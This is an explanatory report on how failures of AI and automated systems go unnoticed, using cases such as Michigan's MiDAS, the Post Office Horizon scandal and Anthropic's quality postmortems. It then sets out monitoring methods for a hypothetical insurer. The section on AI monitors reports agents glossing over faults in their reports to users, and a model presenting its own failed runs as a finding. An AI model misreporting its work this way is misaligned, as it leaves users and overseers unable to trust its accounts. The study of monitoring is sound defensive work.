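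In the 60-day incident, a backup kept failing to reach an external disk. Wu tested six explanations over several weeks, and all were wrong. The Mac's security settings were blocking both the backup and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results. Wu's system recorded these as normal, although an empty result can also mean that the tool had no permission to look. Wu elsewhere calls the 60 days an investigation, so for at least part of that time the failure was known and only its cause was hidden.

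The invented insurer could make the same mistake with complaints. If complaints stopped getting from the call centre to the claims department, the weekly report would show none about the agent, and the claims manager would probably take this as good news.

### Errors that look like good work

A language model can turn an error message into something that reads like a finished piece of work. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and considers it the most dangerous kind of silent failure. The clearest case began in a nightly job that used models to look for connections among about 290 notes:

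1. A note contained a malformed character, which cut short a request to a model. The server replied with an error message.
2. The program that logged errors wrote them to the same channel as its results. The next program therefore stored the error messages as if they were findings.
3. Another model, with instructions to find patterns in the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
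4. The system sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

The model explained a list of errors with a plausible but false story about a crisis at Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. No alarm went off, and every test still passed.

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, here the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, here the shared channel for errors and results. The concealer is the lack of anything that would have made somebody notice. Here, the finished analysis was presumably never compared with its sources.

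The distinction matters because people tend to repair the trigger. Removing one malformed character does little good, since another will eventually arrive. Wu added several protections, the most important of which was a small change that sent error messages to a separate channel, so that no error could reach the second model as a finding. According to Wu, whenever a failure came back, the first repair had dealt only with its trigger.

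The same analysis would help the invented insurer when its agent pays a claim under last year's policy. The trigger might be a customer who renewed the day before a pipe burst. The amplifier is an agent that takes the first policy record it finds and uses it for the payment, the letter and the premium data. The concealer is a payment system that confirms the order without comparing the date of the damage with the policy's dates. Correcting that customer's payment would leave the amplifier and the concealer in place for the next customer.

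About 70% of Wu's silent failures were found because a person read the system's output. The reader might think a digest looked shallow, or wonder why yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed, and still finds more problems this way than the automatic checks do. The software tests found almost none of the 22 failures, partly because a fault that a test caught in time would never have become a silent failure.

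These results come from one system on one computer over eight weeks. Wu designed and operates the system, wrote the study, and classified each incident by type of failure with Claude's help. No independent person classified the incidents, and others might have sorted them differently. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Wu accepts that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The study also excludes failures that were still hidden when it ended, so some may have lasted longer than 60 days. It is good evidence that these mechanisms occur in a real agent system, but weak evidence of how often they occur elsewhere.

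### Faults hidden in an average

Reading the output is a less reliable way to find failures when only a small share of it is wrong. In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what happened and why the company took weeks to find the causes.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. Users complained, but the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The other sometimes discarded the most likely next piece of text.

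On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and extended the fix to all its own platforms by 16 September. It first announced fixes for all the known causes on 12 September in *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

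The 0.8% figure understated the problem for the people affected, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's next requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Other users said they had noticed nothing, which made the reports contradictory.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they couldn't easily study the bad answers. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Even when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change.

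An earlier workaround had also hidden one of the faults. Engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that the most likely piece of text sometimes went missing. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault. That fault came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

Averages can hide errors in any large operation. The fall in an overall average is the share of cases affected multiplied by the average fall among those cases. In the earlier example, the invented insurer's agent settles 1,600 claims a day on its own and underpays 300 water damage claims by £32 each, so the average payment falls by only £6 (300 × £32 ÷ 1,600). If the fault affects just 15 claims a day, perhaps those with handwritten bills, the average falls by 30p, which nobody would notice even though each of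 those policyholders is still £32 short.

### Evidence that arrives after the damage

The outcome lag is the time between an action and the first evidence of whether it was right. A failure with a long outcome lag can be repeated many times before anyone could reasonably have found it. Suppose an insurer's AI agent handles 300 water damage claims a day and wrongly refuses to pay for drying equipment in 1% of them. If mould appears about six months later, the agent will have made the same mistake in about 375 homes (3 a day for 125 working days) by the time the first family complains.

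In 2013 Michigan introduced a computer system called MiDAS to process unemployment claims and look for fraud. Evidence of its failures existed early but took years to reach anyone who would use it. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent. The penalties could be four times the amount in dispute, according to Government Technology, and the state collected them from people's wages and tax refunds.

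The state reviewed 22,427 of these cases in 2016 and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Congressman Sander Levin then called for a review of every automatic finding from the period.

The state next began checking about 28,000 cases in which the computer had identified the supposed fraud but staff had some involvement. By May 2017, it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The staff may have handled different sorts of case, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much they helped. But their involvement clearly didn't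 make the findings reliable.

In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits. The average over the whole quarter is $500 a week, so the worker seems to have earned $500 in every week of the claim. The worker's payslips would show the mistake, but the agency had only the quarterly total. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's incomes in a similar way.

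People who didn't appeal had no hearing at which to produce those payslips. In August 2017 the state finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. WKAR (2017) reported that it reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before. The refunds came to more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). An agency that assumed its decision was right because nobody appealed would have been wrong in most of these cases.

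Some people did appeal, and Government Technology reports that the judges' decisions and internal records suggested problems with MiDAS's data. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that there had been trouble moving records from the 30-year-old computer MiDAS replaced. A successful appeal would normally correct one person's case and leave the system unchanged. In June 2019 the governor put Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants who had helped expose the faults, in charge of the agency, Bridge Michigan reports.

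The state stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the first of these cases. It took another two years to finish looking for the people it had wrongly accused.

### Complaints that nobody believes

The worst delays can occur after somebody has found the fault. The best-known example is Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its British branches in 1999. Horizon was ordinary software rather than AI, and people decided what to do about the shortfalls it reported. But the Post Office treated Horizon's output as proof for years while its users reported that the figures were wrong.

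Some Fujitsu employees knew before installation began that the company's Horizon software could show losses that had not happened, according to the final report of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The time to detection was therefore effectively zero. Postmasters, who ran the branches and were contractually liable for losses, began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The inquiry found that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version could make such errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

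Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters and their staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also used them. About 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and many thousands were held responsible for losses that didn't exist. RTÉ reports that around 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation and that the inquiry said there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

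A single postmaster who disputed a shortfall had little evidence against the computer's figures beyond their own word. In 2009, postmasters formed a campaign group, and about 555 of them eventually sued together. In December 2019, 20 years after the first installations, Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments about Horizon. The judgment (published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026) records that the two sides' technical experts agreed on a range of 12 to 29 faults for which they saw strong evidence of lasting errors in branch accounts. The higher figure came from the postmasters' expert, who later reduced it to 21.

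Horizon kept better evidence, a protected record of everything that happened in a branch, down to the keys that staff pressed. But the Post Office didn't consult the full record before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied on management reports, which the judge found confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong. The clocks in two of the data sources differed by an hour. In 2011, the auditors Ernst & Young also found that several users could change reports, including ones that might serve as evidence, without documented approval.

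The Post Office argued that consulting Fujitsu's full record for every correction would be slow and expensive. The judge accepted this for routine corrections, but saw no good reason not to consult the record in a serious dispute, especially before a prosecution. The invented insurer could adopt the same rule. Its staff don't need to read the agent's full log for every claim, but when a policyholder disputes a payment, they should read the log instead of the agent's summary.

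Fraser blamed the delay on both poor records and "a simple institutional obstinacy", as Computer Weekly reports. According to the Law Gazette, he compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. An organisation that has already punished people based on its data has a strong reason to keep believing the data, because admitting one error would reopen every earlier case.

Users of Claude Code had a much milder version of this experience in 2026. Between 4 March and 16 April, Anthropic made three changes that reduced the quality of the coding agent's work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

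| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on reasoning by default, to respond faster | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The company had announced the first change, so the fault was a bad trade-off rather than a hidden bug. The company's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. The second change introduced a bug that got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the third change, but one test in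 a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

Users began complaining soon after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later attributed the decline to changes it had made to benefit users, and published its full explanation on 23 April. Some users said the response had made them feel "gaslit", and one complained that it made people doubt the quality of their own work. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with users.

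Disbelief of this kind can prolong a failure, because people who think the mistake is their own stop reporting it. Anthropic says it ultimately found the problems because users sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. It said much the same in 2025, when it also promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. But the 2025 faults were in the servers that ran the model, whereas the 2026 ones were in the product around it. The company also found that too few of its staff used exactly the same version of Claude Code as its customers, and has promised to change this. Managers at the invented insurer would make a similar mistake if they tested the agent with clean, typed bills while policyholders sent photographs of crumpled ones.

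### How many failures are silent

Nobody has a reliable general figure for how often failures go unnoticed. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 public incidents from court papers, regulators' documents, research papers, company reports and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people found the problem through a complaint, an audit or a manual check.

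The percentage depends heavily on how Bajaj chose and sorted the incidents. One category covers failures of the tests and monitoring themselves, which are silent by definition, so all five of its incidents count as silent. Without them, the result is 14 of 31, or 45%. The paper's abstract names a different category, operational failures, as the one that is always silent, but none of the 36 incidents belongs to it.

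Bajaj also decided alone whether each incident was silent. A second engineer sorted 20 incidents into categories and agreed with Bajaj every time, but this tested only the categories. The incidents have little in common. They include Air Canada's chatbot, a lawyer who filed court cases invented by ChatGPT, and Horizon, which shouldn't be counted as an AI failure.

If the 36 cases had been a random sample, chance alone would leave a range of about 37% to 68%. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Faults that an alarm catches within minutes rarely reach a court or a newspaper, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. Failures that nobody has discovered are also missing from the collection, which has the opposite effect. An insurer that wanted to know its own rate would have to record, for every failure it finds, how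 long the fault had lasted and who or what first noticed it.

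## Finding slow failures sooner

A failure that nobody notices keeps harming people until someone stops it. The number of people harmed is roughly

people harmed = number harmed per day × (outcome lag + time to recognise the pattern + time to stop)

The outcome lag ends when the first evidence appears. Somebody then has to realise that separate cases share a cause, and somebody has to stop the fault. In the earlier hypothetical example, the insurer's agent had wrongly refused drying equipment to 375 homes before the first mould appeared, so answering complaints faster wouldn't have helped those families. The insurer needed a check that could find wrongful refusals before mould appeared, such as a surveyor's opinion on a few of each week's refusals.

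### One fault and seven ways to look for it

Suppose the insurer's agent starts misreading some handwritten receipts, for example by taking a 7 for a 1 and paying £110 on a receipt for £170. Of the 1,600 claims it settles each day without a reviewer, 80 have handwritten receipts, and it underpays 8 of these. The fault affects 10% of the claims with handwritten receipts but only 0.5% of all 1,600.

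The insurer could look for it in seven ways. The staff times below are invented, and the cheapest method comes first:

| Method | Staff time a day | Would it find the handwriting fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading output as a customer sees it | 6 minutes | Only by luck |
| Sorting complaints by cause | 10 minutes | Yes, if enough policyholders complain |
| Control chart on reopened claims | 10 minutes | Yes, after days or months |
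| Known-answer cases | 20 minutes | Only if enough of the cases are handwritten |
| Reconciliation with independent records | 1 hour | Only if another record has the right total |
| Sample audit | 1.5 to 3 hours | Yes, after days or weeks |
| AI model checking every claim | 3.7 hours, plus the model's fees | Perhaps, unless it misreads the same digits |

### Reading the output and sorting the complaints

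Once a week, someone at the insurer could spend half an hour reading ten finished claims, from the policyholder's first message to the final letter. This kind of reading uncovered most of the failures in Wu's system. It suits faults that are obvious to a customer but hard for a program to detect, such as a polite letter that explains the wrong decision. It is a poor way to find rare faults. Ten random claims have only about a 5% chance of including one with the handwriting fault, and the reader would have to compare the letter with the receipt to notice it.

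Policyholders do have the receipt, and together they see every claim. Using their complaints costs the insurer little, but someone has to count how many are about the same problem.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had no means of seeing how many people were complaining about the same issue, according to BBC News' *Catalogue of errors led to £1bn of state pension underpayments*, so each complaint could look like an isolated case. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayments of State Pension* (2021) put the underpayments at £1,053 million. People, not AI, made the mistakes. The errors affected pensioners who first claimed before April 2016, but the department confirmed a significant problem only in August 2020, according to ICAEW's *NAO investigation DWP underpaid more than 1bn in State Pensions*. Individual pensioners, outside experts and the media had brought it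 to the department's attention.

Whenever staff at the insurer's call centre reopen a claim, they could choose a cause from a short list and record whether the receipt was handwritten. Successful appeals belong in the same count as these reopened claims. The count could still miss some errors, because a policyholder who has lost the receipt may never know that £60 is missing.

### How a cumulative sum chart works

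A control chart plots a figure over time and signals when it moves further than chance would normally take it. Suppose the insurer reopens an average of 32 self-settled claims a day, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 5.6. If everyone hurt by the handwriting fault complains, the average rises to 40.

The simplest chart has a fixed threshold. If the insurer sets it at about 48 reopened claims, the daily count will cross it by chance roughly once in 370 working days. This is the same false alarm rate that JMP, which makes statistical software, lists for an ordinary control chart. But 40 is well below 48, so the insurer would wait an average of 11 days for a day bad enough to cross the threshold.

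A cumulative sum chart adds up smaller excesses. The insurer first picks a reference value halfway between the normal average and the rise it wants to detect, which here is 36. Each day it adds the number of reopened claims to a running total and subtracts 36. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's reopened claims − 36)

On a normal day this takes about 4 off the total, which therefore stays near zero. After the fault begins, it adds about 4 a day. The chart signals when the total passes 17, a limit chosen to give the same rate of false alarms as the simple threshold. The first week of the fault might look like this:

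| Day | Reopened claims | Difference from 36 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 43 | +7 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 44 | +8 | 16 |
| 5 | 41 | +5 | 21 (signal) |

None of these days comes near 48. The average wait for a signal is about 5 days.

Both charts are much slower if only a quarter of those harmed complain. Reopened claims then rise from 32 to 34, and the average wait becomes about 37 days for the cumulative sum and 131 for the simple threshold. The 37-day figure applies only if the insurer has tuned the cumulative sum chart to this smaller rise, with a reference value of 33 and a limit of about 46. With the original settings, the average wait would be about 61 days.

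Suppose policyholders take 10 working days to notice an underpayment and the insurer takes 2 to stop the fault. If everyone complains, the cumulative sum chart limits the harm to 8 × (10 + 5 + 2) = 136 people. If a quarter complain, the total is 8 × (10 + 37 + 2) = 392, compared with 1,144 for the simple threshold. The insurer should still keep the simple threshold for large, sudden faults, because JMP's figures show that it detects changes of three standard deviations or more slightly faster.

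Keeping a separate chart for each kind of claim can reveal a failure much sooner. If handwritten claims normally reopen at the same rate as the others, about 1.6 of them reopen each day. Two extra complaints a day would more than double that number, and a cumulative sum chart of handwritten claims alone would signal in about 5 days instead of 37.

Each extra chart also adds false alarms, a problem that *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) raises about tracking many measures at once. With 20 independent charts, each giving one false alarm in 370 days, the insurer would have one about every 18 days. It could raise the limits to get fewer false alarms, but then it would miss more real changes. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off by adding an artificial change to data on patient subgroups in 48 test runs. With the lowest limit,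 the cumulative sum chart found 41 of the 48 changes and gave 59 false alarms. With a limit twice as high, it found 38 and gave 11 false alarms, but took about twice as long on average to find the changes. One false alarm every 18 days seems tolerable if checking it takes an hour.

Busy periods can also cause false alarms. After a storm, the insurer will reopen more claims simply because it has settled more. For data like this, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends alarm limits that change daily to keep the chance of a false alarm constant.

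Adjusting the chart will not reveal a fault that was already there when the chart began. If the agent had misread handwriting since its first day, 40 reopened claims would be the normal figure.

### Known-answer cases

The insurer can also give the agent old claims that experienced handlers have settled, and compare its answers with theirs every night. Unlike seeded errors, which test reviewers, these claims test the agent. They have almost no outcome lag because the right answer is already on file.

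Fixed test cases are particularly good at detecting a supplier's unannounced change. Bajaj describes how developers noticed altered behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, although nobody had announced an update. The evidence came from posts on a developer forum about a week after the change began. A company running 50 fixed cases a night might have seen it the next morning.

The cases can only reveal errors on the kinds of claims they include. If the insurer picks 50 old claims at random, there is only a 22% chance that at least one has the kind of handwriting the agent misreads. Rerunning the same 50 claims every night doesn't improve the odds of finding the problem much, because the agent will probably keep getting them right. If the set includes 30 handwritten receipts, the chance that at least one has that kind of handwriting is about 96%.

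A good score can also hide a change it doesn't measure. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. An insurer that scored only the payments wouldn't notice if the agent began sending everyone the same letter.

Each month, the insurer should replace some of the cases with recent claims, especially ones the agent got wrong. It should keep the photographs exactly as policyholders sent them. Handlers also need to update the answers when prices change, or the agent's correct answers will be marked wrong.

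### Reconciliation with independent records

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's records with records from another source. The insurer could compare the payments the agent ordered with the bank's list of completed payments, and check the policy it used for each claim against the dates in the policy database. These comparisons can cover all 1,600 claims and would catch rejected payments, duplicates and lapsed policies within a day or two.

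They would not catch the handwriting fault. The agent misread the amount as £110, then ordered and recorded that amount, and the bank paid it. The records all agree because they come from the same misreading.

The insurer could create an independent record by asking policyholders to type in the total when they upload a receipt. Software would compare that figure with the agent's and send any mismatch to a person. Policyholders will sometimes mistype the total, and a few will inflate it, but a mismatch only leads to someone checking the receipt. For this fault, the extra form field could well be more useful than any other measure in this section.

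The software should compare individual payments, because daily totals can agree even when each policyholder has received the next one's money. It should also report differences without correcting them. Wu's checking program also made corrections, and a bug in it created the same duplicate entries three times.

### How many claims to audit

A sample audit is slower work, but it can find faults that nobody has complained about and no other record reveals. If a share *p* of claims are wrong and auditors have a catch rate of *d*, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* random claims is

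1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *pd*. The handwriting fault gives these figures:

| Audit | Share wrong | Catch rate | Claims needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 random claims a day | 0.5% | 100% | 598 | 20 |
| 30 random claims a day | 0.5% | 60% | 998 | 33 |
| 15 handwritten claims a day | 10% | 100% | 29 | 2 |
| 15 handwritten claims a day | 10% | 60% | 49 | 3 to 4 |

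Auditing the right group finds the fault about ten times sooner with half as many audits. The outcome lag is zero because an auditor can compare the receipt with the payment on the day the agent pays. If the insurer again takes 2 days to stop the fault, 8 × (20 + 2) = 176 people are underpaid when random auditing takes 20 days to find it, compared with 8 × (2 + 2) = 32 when targeted auditing takes 2 days.

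These are waits for near certainty, so they aren't directly comparable with the average waits for the charts. The average wait for the first error in the 30 random claims is only about 7 days, if the auditors catch every error. But one error may look like a one-off, and reaching a 95% chance of finding two would take about 32 days.

To target its audits, the insurer has to guess where the next fault will be. It can make reasonable guesses from the agent's past mistakes and from recent changes, such as a new type of receipt. It could use half of its 30 daily audits on the groups it suspects and choose the rest at random. The random half can catch faults that nobody guessed, but on its own it would need 40 days to find one this rare.

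Auditors also have to check the right thing. Civil Service World's *Human error saw DWP underpay more than £1bn in pensions, NAO reveals* reports that the pensions department's quality checks concentrated on changes to a person's details, such as a new address, and not on whether the whole payment was right. The average underpayment was about £8,900. At the insurer, an auditor who read only the agent's summaries would never catch the handwriting fault, however many cases they sampled.

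### AI models as monitors

An AI model can check every claim, which no affordable team of auditors could do. Suppose the model catches 60% of the underpayments and wrongly flags 2% of the correct claims. It would flag about 37 claims a day, fewer than 5 of them real underpayments. Reviewing the flags at 6 minutes each would take people 3.7 hours a day, longer than auditing 30 random claims.

Agents are bad at noticing quiet faults, so having them report their own faults would be cheaper but unreliable. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) put several kinds of fault into agents' tools. The agents noticed three kinds about equally often, although each called for a different response. Their detection rate was 32 percentage points lower when the fault came without an error message. They missed 41% of these faults, and in some trials they smoothed over the inconsistency when reporting to the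 user. The insurer's agent also gets no error message when it reads a 7 as a 1.

A separate model might do better, but it may overrate work like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers the others ranked among the worst. Scoring against written criteria didn't remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found it in models that scored this way, and in tests of medical advice and coding it grew with the length of the answer.

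*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that some apparent self-preference is justified, because a strong model that always prefers its own work to a weak model's may be right. Ansari and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer.

Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgment. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met those standards. An earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. Epoch tested how well models do such work, not how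 well they check it, so this is only indirect evidence about monitors. But whether the agent handled a claim well is an open-ended question, and an insurer shouldn't rely on a model's answer to it.

A narrower question would be better. The insurer could give a model from another company only the photograph, ask it for the total, and have ordinary software compare the answer with the payment. That way, the model never receives the agent's explanation and isn't asked to approve anything.

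AI monitors can also mistake their own faults for discoveries. In the earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Similarly, an AI monitor that received blurred copies of the insurer's receipts might report that the agent had suddenly become worse at reading them. Wu's AI observer did find real faults, but it once saw only part of a message and reported that the message had been cut short.

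Even a correct alarm may not show where the fault is. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), some published methods identify the step where an agent went wrong in only around one case in ten, so people will usually have to find the faulty step themselves.

The evidence supports using AI monitors to choose which claims people look at. It doesn't support treating the claims they pass as checked.

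### Why two checks may be little better than one

Suppose the insurer has two checks that each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, so together they catch 60% + 24% = 84%. If both miss the same errors, the total stays at 60%, and the insurer pays for a second check that catches nothing new. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the total is 72%.

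Different AI monitors often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about how two sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

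Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven.

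Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are minority opinions. Models' errors may also overlap less when they read digits. Still, the result limits how much it can help to use judges from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues advise. A model from another company has no work of its own to favour in the insurer's queue, but it may misread the same handwriting.

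Checks are more likely to be independent when they use different evidence. An AI monitor that works from the agent's transcription of a receipt will repeat every misreading, such as a 7 read as a 1, however good the model is. A policyholder who types in the total may also make mistakes, but those mistakes will have different causes.

The insurer can measure the overlap by giving both checks the same 50 planted errors. If each check catches 30 and the checks are independent, about 8 of the 50 errors should get past both. If 18 get past both, the second check adds very little, and the insurer should replace it with a different kind of check.

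### Testing a monitor by causing the fault

When a monitor never gives an alarm, the system may be healthy or the monitor may be broken. Causing the fault it should report shows which. Wu found 67 empty checks like this, and others that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

To simulate the handwriting fault, the insurer's independent checker could copy the claims system and, in the copy, alter the agent's reading of 8 out of 80 receipts. The checker would then record which monitors raised an alarm, how long they took and whether the alarm reached the person named on the map. Afterwards, the checker would remove the fault and confirm that the alarms stop. If a test has to use the live system, payments and letters need to be blocked, as they are for seeded errors.

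A chart is even easier to test. The checker can take last year's figures for reopened claims, add eight a day from a random date, and record how long the chart takes to signal. Over a hundred repetitions, the delay should average about 5 days. If it averages 15, the real figures probably vary more than the insurer assumed, or the reopened claims come in clusters.

It is easy to set a test that a monitor can't fail. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector for an AI system that extracts figures from technical datasheets. The detector looks for runs that seem to succeed but reach their answer by a defective process. The test created such failures by withholding some of the system's tools, and the detector's rules checked whether the system had used exactly those tools. The detector found all 32 failures with one model and all 21 with another, but the paper acknowledges that this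 result was guaranteed. The detector would have missed a run that used every tool on the wrong document. The live product's detector also had different rules from the one tested.

The insurer should therefore have someone other than the monitor's builder choose the faults, and should test the version that is running. Real past failures are a good source, with some variations that the builder hasn't seen. The number of tests also matters, because a monitor that catches 10 planted faults out of 10 could still have a true catch rate as low as 72%, by the Wilson formula used earlier for seeded errors.

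The alarm should also reach people by a route that doesn't depend on the system it monitors. If the agent emails its own alerts and the email connection fails, the insurer won't be alerted to that failure or any other.

The checker should repeat the test every three months, and whenever the agent, the monitor or the data passed between them changes. If a monitor fails the test, the lack of alerts since its last successful test is no longer evidence that the agent was working properly, and somebody needs to check that period by other means.

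## Acting on a warning: stopping the system and repairing the harm

Monitoring shortens a failure only if somebody acts on what it finds. The organisation then has to stop the fault, find the people it harmed, correct their cases and decide when the AI may start again. It can prepare for most of this before it knows what will go wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of not preparing. Government lawyers objected to its method before it began, but it still ran for more than four years.

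### What to prepare before a warning comes

The invented insurer needs to be able to stop part of its agent as well as all of it. For example, a setting in the payment system could hold every claim with a handwritten receipt while the agent settles the rest. The insurer should test each setting, including on claims the agent is halfway through. If the process is badly designed, stopping the agent might leave a payment ordered but the letter unsent, and restarting it might send the payment twice.

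Somebody also has to do the agent's work while it is off. Suppose the insurer has trained enough staff in other departments to settle 300 claims a day by hand in an emergency, which takes 75 hours of work. If the whole agent stopped, 1,300 claims a day would still go unsettled, and after a five-day week 6,500 households would be waiting. The insurer therefore needs an order of priority, perhaps starting with families who have no heating or nowhere to sleep. The emergency staff should also settle some live claims every few months, so that they find problems such as expired passwords before an emergency.

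Records have to include what the agent received as well as what it concluded. If the log contains only the figure £110, nobody can later discover that the receipt was for £170. The insurer should keep the photograph, along with the policy record and the price list as they stood that day. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which may be too short. In the earlier example of wrongly refused drying equipment, mould took about six months to appear, so the insurer could delete the records of the first cases just as the first complaints arrived.

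### Interventions short of switching off

According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), people may avoid an emergency stop because it is costly and the restart is slow. They then tend to let the process run or find unofficial ways around it. Herrmann proposes designing systems for "intervenability", so that people can temporarily change what an automated system does without shutting it down.

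One of Herrmann's examples is the automatic braking system in some lorries, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the system for a set time, then switch it back on and notify the driver.

Herrmann arranges interventions in six levels, according to how much planning they require. At the invented insurer, they might look like this:

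| Level | What a person changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts one decision on hold | Waits for a plumber to send a legible bill |
| 2 | Changes one decision | Raises a payment from £110 to £170 |
| 3 | Changes the data or a rule for one case | Corrects the price of a rare tile for this claim |
| 4 | Tries out a change to see its effect | Reruns a claim with a clearer photograph |
| 5 | Changes a rule for one type of future case, for a limited time | Sends all handwritten receipts to people for two weeks |
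| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Also holds the letters and keeps these claims out of the premium figures |

Level 5 is often the right response to a suspected fault. Level 6 may also be necessary, but it requires a person to anticipate how each change affects the others.

The controls should be as easy to reach as an emergency stop. Everyone affected should be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends, and its effects should be reversible. The software should record each intervention and the employee's reasons for it. Herrmann also expects managers to set rules for who may intervene and when, inform other departments, and support employees who reject the AI's results. If people keep making the same intervention, managers should consider changing the system permanently.

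Herrmann's interventions end automatically, which suits a raised spending limit after a storm but could be dangerous with a suspected fault. If the hold on handwritten receipts expired after two weeks, the agent would go back to misreading them. For suspected faults, the insurer's system should alert the owner on the expiry date but leave the hold in place.

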